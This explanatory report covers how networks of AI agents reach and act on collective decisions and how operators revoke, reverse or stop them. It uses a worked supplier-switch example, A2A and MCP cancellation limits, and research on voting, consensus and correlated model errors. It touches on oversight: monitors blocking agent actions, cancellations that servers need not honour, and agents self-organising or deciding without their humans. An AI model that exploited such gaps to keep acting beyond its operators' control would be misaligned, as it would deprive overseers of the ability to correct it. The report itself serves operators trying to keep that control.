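# Collective decisions among networked AI agents and how they can be reversed

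## What it means for AI agents to decide together

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly plans a step, acts through software tools such as a web browser or a payment system, and observes the result. Organisations now run many agents at once and let them exchange messages or edit the same files. These agents make a collective decision when they settle on a common course of action, such as buying from a particular supplier or pursuing a particular line of a proof, and each then does its part. Agents can act on such a decision before any person has read it, so whoever runs them needs to know how these decisions come about and how to reverse them.

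### Agents, fleets and the links between them

An agent works in a loop, whereas a chatbot answers once and waits. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework that Gradient Institute prepared for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) count a system as an agent only if it has this loop. They describe three parts of an agent. The model plans. A "harness" turns the model's output into actions and feeds the outcomes back to it, and can include checkpoints where a person must approve the next step. A "scaffold" gives the model access to tools and extra modules, such as memory.

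One specification can run many times. Each running copy, or instance, has its own context, meaning the instructions, messages and results it has received so far. Two instances of the same model can therefore have different information and make different choices. Reid and colleagues treat each instance as a separate agent.

A fleet is a large number of agents, often copies of one model, that one organisation deploys and can change or stop. That organisation is the operator. Some fleets have an orchestrator, which is an agent or an ordinary program that assigns work to the other agents. In coding products, for example, a lead agent already starts several worker agents and gives each a piece of the job.

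A shared network is anything that lets one agent affect another, such as a channel for plain English messages, structured requests between programs, or a common folder of files. It need not be built for conversation, so two assistants that work for different employees and edit the same calendar are linked even if they never address each other. Reid and colleagues use this link to distinguish a multi-agent system from several agents that merely run at the same time, because it makes each agent's choices depend on the others', and the design of any single agent no longer fully predicts what the group does.

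In this report, words such as "plan" and "decide" describe behaviour. Reid and colleagues say that an agent plans when it produces output that people would associate with planning if a person had produced it, without implying that the agent has understanding or intent. This report uses "decide" in the same way, and its definition of a collective decision below depends only on what the agents do.

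### How large fleets were in 2026

The best public figures come from two AI companies' accounts of their own work. In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers, among other things, how well the company oversees its agents. According to Mint's news report on the post, *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checks every action before the agent takes it. That month it analysed more than a billion agent decisions and blocked about one in 47,000.

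Individual agents made those billion decisions separately, so they are not group decisions. The 30,000 is a count of agents running on one platform. It does not show how many of them were in contact with each other, and a fleet of that size could consist of thousands of small teams or of agents working alone.

On 8 September, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that an internal system had produced a proof about the equations of fluid motion. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, roughly 10,000 agents worked together for about 88 hours and exchanged 2.7 million messages. That is about 270 messages per agent and eight or nine per second across the group, too many for a person to read as they arrived. Nobody had independently verified the proof when the article appeared, but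 the number of agents does not depend on whether the proof is right.

Groups of 10,000 agents may be larger than necessary. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent systems at OpenAI, had no evidence that the problem needed that many; 1,000 might have done nearly as well, but OpenAI had not run the comparison because of its cost. In Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Opus 5.5, going from one agent to ten produced the largest gain. A hundred agents did much better than ten or thirty when all had two hours, but the smaller groups caught up when given more time. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an April 2026 project in which only nine Claude agents ran experiments on an AI safety problem and shared their findings through a common forum.

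Ordinary firms were well behind the laboratories in getting agents to coordinate. Reid and colleagues consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial companies and startups in mid-2026 and found that few had set out to do this. Many firms had several agents, but in customer-facing systems often only one was active at a time, and it passed the whole case to the next. The researchers had not yet seen an organisation deliberately connect agents across several business functions, though they expected that doing so would later bring efficiency benefits.

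### Telling a collective decision from its lookalikes

A collective decision is a choice that several agents both treat as settled for the group and act on. Conversation alone meets neither condition. At a dinner for technology founders and investors in New York, 14 of the guests' agents held their own discussion in a chatroom at the same time. One agent challenged the rest to name a decision they could make with other agents without involving their humans. One human guest, quoted in The Indian Express, said, "They didn't achieve anything, but it was fascinating to watch them try". The agents exchanged opinions for half an hour and, by that account, settled nothing that any of them had to carry out.

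Cases where the agents do all act alike are harder to judge. Suppose a firm sells kitchen equipment and buys its kettles from Supplier A. Five agents run the trade, one each for buying, stock, pricing, payments and customer messages. They share a message channel and a log of their decisions. One week, all five switch to Supplier B. If they exchanged messages about the change, treated the question as closed and went ahead, they made a collective decision. The same switch could also have come about in two other ways.

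Copies of one model can make the same choice without any contact. Suppose the firm had five branches, each with its own buying agent, and the agents were unlinked copies of one model. All five read the same report of late deliveries and move to Supplier B. They share only a model and a document, though from outside their matching choices look like agreement. Reid and colleagues warn that when many instances come from one specification, a single flaw repeats identically across all of them, which has no parallel among employees who think independently. The remedy is to correct the shared model or document, because correcting one branch's agent leaves the other four as they were and there is no group decision to revoke.

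Agents can also act alike because the operator told each of them to. If the purchasing manager instructs all five agents to use Supplier B, the decision is the manager's, and the manager can end it with a second instruction. This case can become a collective decision more easily than the first, since operators often set a goal and leave the means open. A manager who asks the agents to cut the cost of kettles by a tenth has decided on the saving, but if the agents then agree among themselves to drop Supplier A, they have made that choice as a group. If an orchestrator is an ordinary program that passes on the manager's instruction, the decision remains the manager's, but if it is itself an agent, picks Supplier B, and the others treat the matter as closed, the group has decided through a leader.

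We can separate these cases fairly well by asking whether the other agents would have acted differently if one agent had sent a different message, or none. The unconnected branches would have acted the same, as would agents under the manager's order, provided that each received the order directly. If the other agents would have acted differently, the choice came at least partly from the exchange between agents. People can seldom rerun a week of trading to find out, so in practice they depend on records of who sent what and when. Reid and colleagues warn that someone may have to piece the chain of actions together afterwards, depending on how an organisation designs its logs. Agents can also form groups that no operator planned. Understanding AI recounts that in July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents organised themselves into teams without any prompting.

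### The life of a decision

The kettle firm's change of supplier shows how a decision unfolds from beginning to end. It starts as a proposal, a course of action the group has not yet accepted. On Monday morning the buying agent posts that Supplier A has delivered late three times and that Supplier B offers a similar kettle for €18. The stock agent answers that the firm has nine days' stock left and that Supplier B can deliver in six. The pricing agent calculates that the lower cost would allow a lower price. At this stage the buying agent could still withdraw the proposal without anyone outside the firm noticing.

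Adoption is the point from which the agents treat the proposal as the group's decision. At 10:40 the buying agent logs that Supplier B replaces Supplier A from that day, and the other four begin their parts of the change without reopening the question. The log entry helps to date the adoption, but whether the group has adopted the proposal depends on how the agents act. If the other four had ignored the entry, the group would have adopted nothing. If they had all begun to work with Supplier B at 10:20 because of the discussion, adoption would have come before the entry. The moment of adoption can be very hard to find in groups with no procedure for deciding.

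Execution follows, and by Wednesday the five agents have done this:

| Agent | Actions after adoption | Outsiders affected |
|---|---|---|
| Buying | Cancels an open order for 3,000 kettles with Supplier A; orders 4,000 from Supplier B for €72,000 | Both suppliers |
| Stock | Reserves warehouse space for the new delivery | The warehouse company |
| Payments | Pays Supplier B a deposit of €21,600; instructs the bank to pay the remaining €50,400 on Friday | Supplier B and the bank |
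| Pricing | Cuts the price of a kettle in the online shop from €45 to €42 | 130 customers who buy at the new price |
| Customer messages | Emails 1,900 customers about a different model and a new delivery date | Everyone who received the email |

The log records one decision, and the table lists seven actions that follow from it. Some of these have consequences of their own. For example, Supplier B's lower cost led to the price cut, which led to the 130 sales. Almost everything in the right-hand column is now beyond the firm's direct control.

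### Revoking, reversing and stopping

On Wednesday afternoon the purchasing manager discovers that Supplier B's kettles have no safety certificate. The manager may want to do any of three things, which everyday phrases such as "call it off" don't distinguish. All three would fit into the category Reid and colleagues call recovery controls, which covers measures that detect a failure under way and limit its consequences, but each leaves something different in place.

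Revocation means that the agents stop acting on the decision. The manager has the log entry marked as withdrawn, all five agents read the change, and the buying agent places no more orders with Supplier B. As with adoption, whether revocation has happened depends on what the agents do. If the stock agent misses the notice and keeps preparing for the delivery, the group has only partly revoked its decision. Even a complete revocation does not undo the decision's effects. Supplier B still has the deposit and an order for 4,000 kettles. Supplier A has lost its order and may have sold the goods to someone else. The shop still charges €42, and 1,900 people have received an email about a kettle the firm no longer intends to sell.

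Reversal deals with those effects. The pricing agent can put the price back to €45, and the payments agent can cancel Friday's transfer if the bank has not yet made it. The firm cannot recall an email that customers have already read, so it needs a compensating action, which is a new action that offsets one that cannot be erased. It could send a correction to the 1,900 customers, for example. Where money has changed hands, the usual compensating action is a refund. Reversal without revocation is possible, but it tends not to last. If the payments agent recovers the deposit while the decision stays in force, the buying agent may find on Thursday that the firm has no paid order for kettles and place another one with Supplier B.

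The manager could stop the agents within minutes on Wednesday, and none of them would send another order or email. But the log would still contain Monday's entry. When the firm started its agents again, perhaps as fresh instances with no context from earlier in the week, they would read the log, learn that Supplier B had replaced Supplier A, and continue from there. The decision would remain in effect after every agent that took part in it had stopped, because it was in the shared log as well as in the agents' own contexts.

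A stop also halts the agents that could have made repairs. If the payments agent is switched off, the bank still has its instruction and will send Supplier B the remaining €50,400 on Friday unless a person cancels the transfer first. The manager might do better to revoke the decision, keep the payments agent running long enough to cancel the transfer, and stop only the agents that continue to act on the old entry. This works only if the agents read the revocation and comply with it. If the manager has reason to doubt that they will, an immediate stop may be better, even though people then have to find the outstanding orders and payments themselves. The manager can choose between these options because one firm operates all five agents. If Supplier B's own sales agent had been part of the agreement, the manager could not have stopped it.

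## How agents exchange information and divide a goal

An agent can act on a group's decision only after it learns of it, and how it learns affects how much else it learns at the same time. Agents can exchange information by writing to each other directly, through an orchestrator, or by leaving it in a shared place for others to find. A fleet can use all three routes at once.

### Three routes for information

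Suppose Supplier B's offer to the kettle firm had said near the end that the safety certificate was still pending. The buying agent would have read this, but whether the other four agents learned of it would depend on how the firm had connected them.

If the agents write to each other directly, only the addressee reads a message. The buying agent might mention the certificate to the customer-messages agent, which has to describe the kettle, and send the payments agent only the price. The payments agent then pays the deposit without having read about the certificate, and no agent holds the whole conversation. The agents may also read messages at different times. If "go ahead" reaches everyone at 10:40 and "wait for the certificate" follows a minute later, an agent that was busy reads both messages together, while one that checks constantly may already have acted. Unless the operator keeps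 a separate log, the messages exist only in the contexts of the agents that exchanged them and can disappear when those agents shut down.

When a system has an orchestrator, the other agents report to it and read only what it sends back. The orchestrator decides what to forward, to whom and in what order. The operator can find the full picture in one place, but one bad summary affects all the other agents. If the orchestrator shortens a six-page offer to "€18, six days", none of them will read about the certificate in the offer. Forwarding the original text avoids this loss but gives each agent more to read. Reid and colleagues see little room for miscommunication in the customer-facing systems that hand over a case in full.

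A shared place, such as a folder or a message board, lets every agent with access read the complete offer. Even an agent that starts work days later can read it, whether or not the buying agent knows it exists. But agents see new information only when they look. The payments agent might open the folder at 10:30, before the offer is there, and not return until the deposit has gone. Another agent might open a file after someone has overwritten the version it needed. The buying agent also can't tell whether anyone has read its note unless readers mark it as read.

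The same gaps matter when agents withdraw a decision. A retraction sent by direct message has to reach every agent that learned of the decision, directly or second-hand, whereas agents using a shared log need to change only one entry.

### What A2A and MCP carry

Agents built by different companies need a common format for their exchanges. The two main open standards are the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which connects agents to other agents, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects an agent to tools and data. *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026) explains them with an imagined restaurant that urgently needs an ingredient. The restaurant's agent uses A2A to ask suppliers' agents for a price and a delivery date, and MCP to look up stock in the restaurant's own inventory system.

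Google published A2A in April 2025, and version 1.0 dates from March 2026. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, reduces it to four kinds of object:

- An agent card, which the agent's owner publishes at a fixed web address, describes what the agent can do, how to reach it and how to log in.
- A message carries text, files or structured data.
- A task is a piece of work with an identifier, a history and a current state, such as working, waiting for input, completed or cancelled.
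- An artifact is whatever the task produces, such as a document.

The agent that requests the work has no access to the other agent's tools, memory or plans. If the kettle firm's buying agent placed its order with Supplier B's sales agent through A2A, it could follow the order from one state to the next but could not see whether the sales agent had passed part of the work to a third company.

A2A's core operations let an agent send messages and look up, list, follow or cancel tasks. None of them lets several agents vote on a proposal or adopt it together in some other way. Agents can send each other ballots as ordinary messages, but their operators must then settle who may vote, what the quorum is and when the count closes. Developers could also add a common procedure, because A2A allows extensions that add data, operations or rules for tasks. The extensions that Jones and Blount describe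 deal with checkout and payment.

MCP does not provide for group decisions either. In its current version, released on 28 July, each request passes between one client program and one server (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Its closest feature to a joint decision is a check with the user in the middle of a request. In an example from *2026-07-28 release candidate* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the server asks whether to delete three files and proceeds only after the client sends an answer.

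Both protocols let an agent ask to cancel a single task, which is much less than revoking a decision. Under the A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, the receiving side attempts the cancellation but success is "not guaranteed", and trying to cancel a finished task produces an error. The Model Context Protocol's *Tasks extension*, an optional addition for long-running work, is looser still. The server must acknowledge the request but need not stop the work, so a task can run to completion after the server has acknowledged the request to cancel it. The client may delete its own records as soon as it sends the request and need not check what happened. An agent that treats the acknowledgement as proof that the task stopped could therefore be wrong and never find out. It would be safer to keep checking until the task reaches a final state.

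A group's decision usually leads to many tasks. In A2A, an agent can list the tasks that belong to one conversation and then cancel them one at a time. MCP's designers removed the equivalent list because a server often has no reliable way to tell which tasks belong to which caller. An MCP agent that loses a task's identifier has no standard way to find the task again, and the extension advises clients to keep identifiers in durable storage. To revoke its change of supplier, the kettle firm would need its own record of which tasks followed from that decision.

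### Splitting a goal and merging the results

Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, set out the classic procedure for dividing work among computers that have no permanent leader. It goes like this:

1. A computer with a large task splits it into smaller ones and becomes their manager.
2. The manager announces each task to the others, with a short description, the conditions for taking part, the information it wants in a bid and a deadline.
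3. Computers with spare capacity compare the announcements they have received and bid for tasks that suit them.
4. The manager compares the bids and awards the task to a contractor.
5. The contractor does the work and sends reports. It can also split its task further and become a manager in turn.
6. The manager merges the results.

Each contract is an agreement between two parties, in which the contractor chooses what to bid for and the manager chooses among the bids, so the group never votes. Smith also let a manager withdraw a task by sending a termination message, which makes the contractor stop work and end any subcontracts it has awarded. In principle this is stronger than cancellation in A2A or MCP, because the order to stop passes down the whole chain. But it relies on every computer following the same program, and a firm can't assume that about agents that other firms operate.

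Bidding is useful when the bidders have information that the manager lacks. The restaurant's agent gets each supplier's price and delivery date only when that supplier's agent quotes them. Copies of one model in one fleet have the same abilities, so their bids would differ mainly in how busy they were and what they had already read. This may be why the orchestrators in coding products assign the work without asking for bids.

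Anthropic described such an orchestrator in *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025). A lead agent receives a user's question, plans the research and saves the plan to a separate memory in case its context grows too long and the early part is lost. It then creates several worker agents, often three to five. Each gets an objective, a format for its answer, advice on tools and sources, and limits on what to cover. The workers search at the same time and report to the lead agent, which either creates more workers or writes the answer. Another agent then adds the citations.

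This procedure keeps Smith's splitting, reporting and merging but replaces the announcement and the bids with an instruction. On Anthropic's internal test of research tasks, a team with Claude Opus 4 in the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 workers scored 90.2% higher than a single Opus 4 agent. Such teams used about 15 times as many tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) as an ordinary chat, so part of the gain may come from the extra computation rather than from how the agents divided the work.

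In the version Anthropic described, the lead agent waited for a whole batch of workers to finish before it continued. While it waited, it could not redirect them, and they could not coordinate with each other. If one worker discovered that the question was based on a mistake, the others would keep researching it until the batch was done. The merge could also lose detail, since the lead agent worked from reports. Anthropic's engineers suggested that workers save their full results in a shared file store and send the lead agent only a reference to them, which combines relay with a shared place.

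### Network shape and the speed of agreement

The lead agent and its workers form a star, in which each worker is linked only to the lead agent. In a chain, each agent is linked only to the agents before and after it. In an all-to-all network, every agent is linked to every other. A star or a chain of n agents has n − 1 links. An all-to-all network has n(n − 1)/2 links, because each agent has n − 1 links and every link joins two agents.

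| Shape | Links among 10 agents | Links among 100 agents | Most steps a message needs among 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 9 | 99 | 2 |
| Chain | 9 | 99 | 99 |
| All-to-all | 45 | 4,950 | 1 |

If every agent sends one message over each of its links, 100 agents exchange 198 messages in a star and 9,900 in an all-to-all network. The star needs far fewer messages, but the agent at the centre has to read 99 of them, and if it fails, the others lose contact with one another. A chain splits in two if an agent in the middle fails. An all-to-all network stays connected whichever agent drops out.

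In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues tested how the connections between agents affect how quickly they agree. Twenty agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, started with opinions for, against or neutral on subjects such as Bitcoin, veganism and remote work. They exchanged statements with their neighbours for 80 rounds, and another model scored each statement. Most of the networks linked agents at random, some with more links than others, while a few were rings or connected every agent to every other. Views usually converged, faster and more completely in networks with more links.

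The researchers compared these results with DeGroot's model, in which each agent's new opinion is a weighted average of its own last opinion and its neighbours'. In that model, disagreement eventually shrinks by a constant factor each round. The factor, λ, is the second-largest eigenvalue (by absolute size) of the table of weights. It lies between 0 and 1, and it is larger when the agents have few links or hold firmly to their own views. The number of rounds that disagreement takes to halve is

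t = ln 2 / (−ln λ).

Disagreement halves every round when λ is 0.5, and every six to seven rounds when λ is 0.9. The times measured in the experiments were close to those the formula predicts.

We can use the formula to estimate how quickly agents would converge in stars and chains, which the experiments did not include. If 20 agents each give 60% of the weight to their own last opinion and divide the rest equally among their neighbours, disagreement would halve in about 1.3 rounds in an all-to-all network, 1.4 in a star, 35 in a ring and 127 in a chain. The star would be almost as fast as the all-to-all network while using 19 links instead of 190. However, in this model the central agent's first opinion would count for as much in the final outcome as those of the other 19 combined.

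The model correctly predicted whether agents would end up for, against or neutral in only 32% of cases, though, about as often as guessing would. Groups that started in favour of Bitcoin could turn against it, while groups that started against it tended to stay against it. On veganism, opinions tended to move towards approval. Yazici and colleagues suggest that the language model's training may have produced these leanings. If so, extra links would bring a group to its answer sooner without improving the answer. The agents had no task to carry out, so the experiments measured how fast opinions converge, which may differ from how fast a group adopts a plan and acts on it.

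### Training agents to work together

Researchers or engineers chose the network in all of these examples. OpenAI has begun to leave more of that choice to the agents. Its researcher Noam Brown said in interviews covered by Understanding AI that the company now trains some models in environments with other agents. The models get tools for messaging each other, and the training encourages them to reach goals together. In 2025, Brown had criticised the field for relying on methods that needed too much handholding and would not scale.

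Brown called this behaviour "a very difficult thing to train". Earlier reasoning models had learned to think alone, and messages from other agents disrupted their work. He attributed the improvement mainly to models becoming more general and powerful. He did not say what else OpenAI had changed, so outsiders can't tell how much training with other agents contributed. Brown gave most of the credit for the Navier–Stokes result to the strength of the underlying model and less than a tenth to teamwork.

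Other evidence on the value of larger teams is mixed. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, estimated how well groups of agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol divide up work. On a measure where 1 means the agents never get in each other's way, he put them between 0.5 and 0.7, similar to human teams. If speed grows as the number of workers raised to that power, as in the usual economic model, ten times as many agents would work about three to five times as fast. Researchers at Microsoft and the University of California, Berkeley, found a larger benefit on some tests. Their teams outscored single agents that had ample time and resources, and every agent that worked alone failed at one of the tasks.

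In a hand-designed hierarchy, the operator knows before the work starts which agent assigns tasks, and can send it a correction or a withdrawal. Agents trained to collaborate can choose a different arrangement for each goal, which helps when nobody can foresee the subtasks. The operator then has to work out from their messages which agent is coordinating the others. If the kettle firm's agents had arranged themselves this way on Monday, the purchasing manager would have had to find the coordinating agent on Wednesday before asking it to cancel anything.

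## Choosing by vote, by discussion or by a leader

When agents in a group prefer different courses of action, they need a way to choose one. They can count votes, talk until enough of them agree, or leave the choice to one agent. The procedure affects how often the group is right, how much computation it uses, and how easily anyone can tell afterwards when the group adopted the decision.

### How each procedure works

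*Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compares four kinds of voting and three kinds of consensus. The master's thesis behind it, *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (Kaesberg, 2024), adds a judge. In each case, three agents discuss a question in rounds, each sending one message per round. The last column of the table shows how many rounds the groups needed on a general-knowledge test.

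| Procedure | What each agent contributes | How the group gets its answer | Rounds needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple vote | One vote | Most votes wins | 3 in 99% of cases |
| Ranked vote | All answers in order of preference | Lowest sum of ranks wins | 3 in 91% |
| Cumulative vote | Up to 25 points, divided among the answers | Most points wins | 3 in 94% |
| Approval vote | A vote for every answer it accepts | Most approvals wins | 3 in 27%; no decision after 5 in 59% |
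| Majority or supermajority consensus | Agreement or disagreement with the previous agent | More than 50% or 66% agree | 1 in about 80% |
| Unanimity consensus | Agreement or disagreement with the previous agent | All agree | 1 in 60% |
| Judge | Its own final answer | A new agent reads the answers and writes the group's | Always 3 |

Voting took 3.38 rounds on average and consensus 1.42, but agents couldn't vote before the third round, so much of the difference comes from the experiment's design. Three agents send nine messages in three rounds before casting any ballots. If their first answers counted as votes, they would need only those three answers and a tally. Having a judge decide instead would require one more answer but would rule out ties.

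The voting rules can produce different winners from the same opinions. Suppose three of the kettle firm's agents rank the suppliers B, C, A, and the other two rank them C, A, B. Supplier B wins a simple vote by three to two. In a ranked vote, where the lowest total wins, B's ranks add up to 9 and C's to 8, so the winner is C, which no agent ranks last. C would also win an approval vote if every agent approved its first two choices. In practice, approval voting often failed because the agents approved nearly every option, which led to ties.

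After a tie, Kaesberg's agents discussed for another round and voted again. If they were still tied at the round limit, the system used the first agent's answer. *ARLArena* (2026) describes a procedure that uses an odd number of agents, stops once more than half give the same answer, and otherwise picks one of the final answers at random. An odd number prevents ties between two options, but five agents can still split 2–2–1 among three. When a vote on a purchase fails, keeping the current supplier would be safer, because the other fallbacks can commit the firm to a choice that most of its agents rejected.

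### When a majority is better than one agent

The classic argument for voting is the jury theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists its assumptions. The group chooses between two options, and every voter picks one. All voters are equally likely to be right, and more likely to be right than wrong. They vote independently, without influence from each other or any common outside factor. Under these conditions, the majority in an odd-sized group is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches 1 as the group grows.

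If each of n voters is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k from (n + 1)/2 to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters from n. For five agents that are each right with probability 0.7, we add up the chances that exactly three, four or five are right:

P = 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837.

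A majority's reliability also depends on its margin. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the probability that a majority leading by d votes is right as 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵈ). For these five agents, that is 0.99 after a unanimous vote, 0.93 after a 4–1 vote and 0.70 after a 3–2 vote, which is the same as for one agent's answer.

Suppose that half the time, all five agents repeat a single answer that is right with probability 0.7 instead of voting independently. The majority is then right with probability 0.5 × 0.837 + 0.5 × 0.7, or about 0.77, so the group loses half of its advantage over one agent. Adding more agents can't raise this above 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85. Unanimity also becomes much weaker evidence, since a unanimous group would be right 74% of the time instead of 99%. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves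 that a similar ceiling exists when a common factor affects all the models' errors.

### How independent the agents' errors are

Copies of one model tend to repeat the same answer because they share the model's flaws. Their answers vary because a model chooses its words partly at random, but this randomness doesn't give any copy knowledge that the others lack.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) separates the random scatter in a model's rough numerical estimates from the error in its average answer. Two copies' deviations from the model's average answer to a question were almost uncorrelated, with correlations between −0.010 and 0.032, but all copies shared the error in that average. Averaging more copies removes the random scatter but not the shared error, which can still be worthwhile when the scatter is large. Brenne and Meske (2026), in *Wisdom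 Of The (AI) Crowd*, found that combining estimates, both within one model and across several, cut the average percentage error by up to 37 percentage points.

Using different models in a vote helps less than we might expect, because they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company made the same errors more often, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

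Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, worked out what such correlations do to a vote. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli estimated the number of independent votes to which the panel was equivalent as

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, the panel was worth 2.18 votes. Even an unlimited number of models with that correlation would be worth no more than 1/φ, or about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, whereas independent models with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. The best single model scored 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the best model beat the panel outright.

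People also disagreed about many of these sentences, so some of the models' shared "errors" may be defensible readings. But the same pattern appears in a subject with clearer answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote missed some of these correct answers because the models that were wrong tended to choose the same wrong option.

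Agents can become somewhat more independent if they receive different information. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) used one model to classify speakers at city council meetings in three ways, each with different examples or a different stretch of the recording. The three versions were right 84.7%, 85.2% and 86.7% of the time. Their majority vote was right 87.7% of the time, one percentage point better than the best version, but three independent classifiers with those scores would have reached about 94% by the jury calculation.

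### Voting and consensus compared

Kaesberg and colleagues changed only the decision procedure, to isolate its effect. Their three agents all ran on Llama 3 8B, and each had an expert role suited to the question. The researchers used samples from six tests and ran each combination three times. Consensus did better on the three knowledge tests, by 2.8 percentage points on average, and voting did better on the three reasoning tests, by 13.2 points.

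Results vary widely across the tests in these averages, and Kaesberg's results for the larger Llama 3 70B follow a different pattern. The scores below are percentages of correct answers, except for SQuAD 2.0, where they measure how closely the answer matches the reference. The voting averages leave out approval voting.

| Test | 8B: voting | 8B: consensus | 70B: voting | 70B: consensus | 70B: one agent reasoning step by step |
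|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 51.7 | 54.0 | 73.8 | 72.7 | 75.5 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder version) | 31.1 | 36.0 | 54.6 | 57.2 | 60.8 |
| GPQA (specialist science) | 29.7 | 31.0 | 44.6 | 45.2 | 45.9 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) | 56.7 | 43.6 | 69.9 | 56.4 | 68.0 |
| StrategyQA (questions in several steps) | 58.6 | 58.4 | 80.5 | 79.5 | 78.2 |
| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 54.8 | 28.4 | 59.6 | 60.9 | 66.8 |

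Two-thirds of voting's advantage in reasoning came from the murder mysteries. Kaesberg cautions that the small model had trouble following the instructions on these when it worked alone or by consensus. With the larger model the gap disappeared, and a single agent did better than either kind of group. Voting kept a large lead with both models only on the reading test, where some questions have no answer in the text. With the small model, voting was better at finding an answer that was there, and consensus was better at recognising that there was none, because a consensus group adopted a false answer only after several agents in a row had accepted it.

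In *L-MAD*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on questions about whether articles of Japanese law support a given statement. They concluded that consensus works better for larger models and voting for smaller ones, which tend to accept the first argument they read. Consensus beat voting by 88.5% to 84.8% with the 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, while voting beat consensus by 89.4% to 87.2% with the 8-billion version. These gaps are small given that the tests had only 73 to 109 questions. Groups of Llama 3.1 8B agents scored 68.5% with voting and 64.5% with consensus, both below the 73.1% scored by the best single-agent method. With Qwen3-32B, asking one agent three times and taking the most common answer was slightly better than either voting or consensus among several agents.

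The choice between voting rules seems to matter even less. *AgentCDM* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues) tested six rules and a leader that read every agent's answer and analysis before choosing. Averaged over five models and three tests, all seven methods scored between 65.8% and 66.0%, and a single agent scored 65.9%. Every rule gives much the same result when the agents mostly agree or are wrong in the same way.

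The leader did better when the researchers had it list the competing answers, check each piece of evidence against every answer, choose the answer with the least evidence against it, and then try to refute that choice. This method raised the average to 67.9%, and a leader trained to use it reached 77.5%. Part of that larger gain came from training on the same kind of question as those in the test. The trained leader scored 65.2% on MMLU-Pro after training on it, but 55.0% or 52.0% after training on one of the other tests instead.

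### Whether more discussion helps

More discussion does not always make a group's decisions more accurate. Kaesberg and colleagues varied the number of discussion rounds before a vote from one to ten and found that accuracy tended to fall slightly with more rounds, although it jumped in the tenth. Adding agents raised accuracy slightly. Nguyen and colleagues found the same two trends on legal questions.

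A fair test of discussion also has to compare it with the improvement agents make by reconsidering alone. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) does this with five agents and 4,900 questions. The majority was right 76.22% of the time at first. This rose to 77.35% when the agents read one another's reasoning, and to the same figure when each agent reconsidered alone instead. Discussion used 57% more tokens. It improved individual answers more on questions where the agents had disagreed, but this did not change the majority's overall score.

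Discussion can also turn correct answers into wrong ones. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), groups of ten copies of Ministral-3-8B answered 27.7% of hard arithmetic problems correctly in the first round, 18.3% in the second and 20.7% in the third. Of 100 problems examined that the group solved when its members corrected themselves alone but failed after a debate, 56 were ones that most agents had right before the debate. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) reports that debate made groups more likely to agree unanimously on a wrong answer, and that repeated rounds reduced the number of effectively independent voters.

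*Debate or Vote* (2025) offers a mathematical explanation. In its model, correct and incorrect messages persuade an agent in proportion to how often it reads them. Discussion can move the agent either way, but its expected accuracy in the next round equals its current accuracy (a martingale). Measured accuracy matched this prediction on some tests and fell below it on others. Over five rounds, Qwen2.5-7B agents stayed at about 80% on medical questions but fell from 49% to 40% on formal logic.

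*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) presents this model alongside another, in which debate can beat a majority vote if at least one agent starts with an answer that fits the truth better than any alternative, and some further conditions hold. The two models differ on whether a correct argument has an advantage beyond the number of agents that repeat it. It plausibly does in a proof, where others can check each step, and less so for a half-remembered fact. This may partly explain why results vary so much between tasks. In a pilot with 50 difficult science questions and several combinations of AI models, *When Order Matters* (2026) found that accuracy rose over the first four rounds and then levelled off. A few rounds can therefore help, but none of these experiments supports the general claim that longer discussion gives better decisions.

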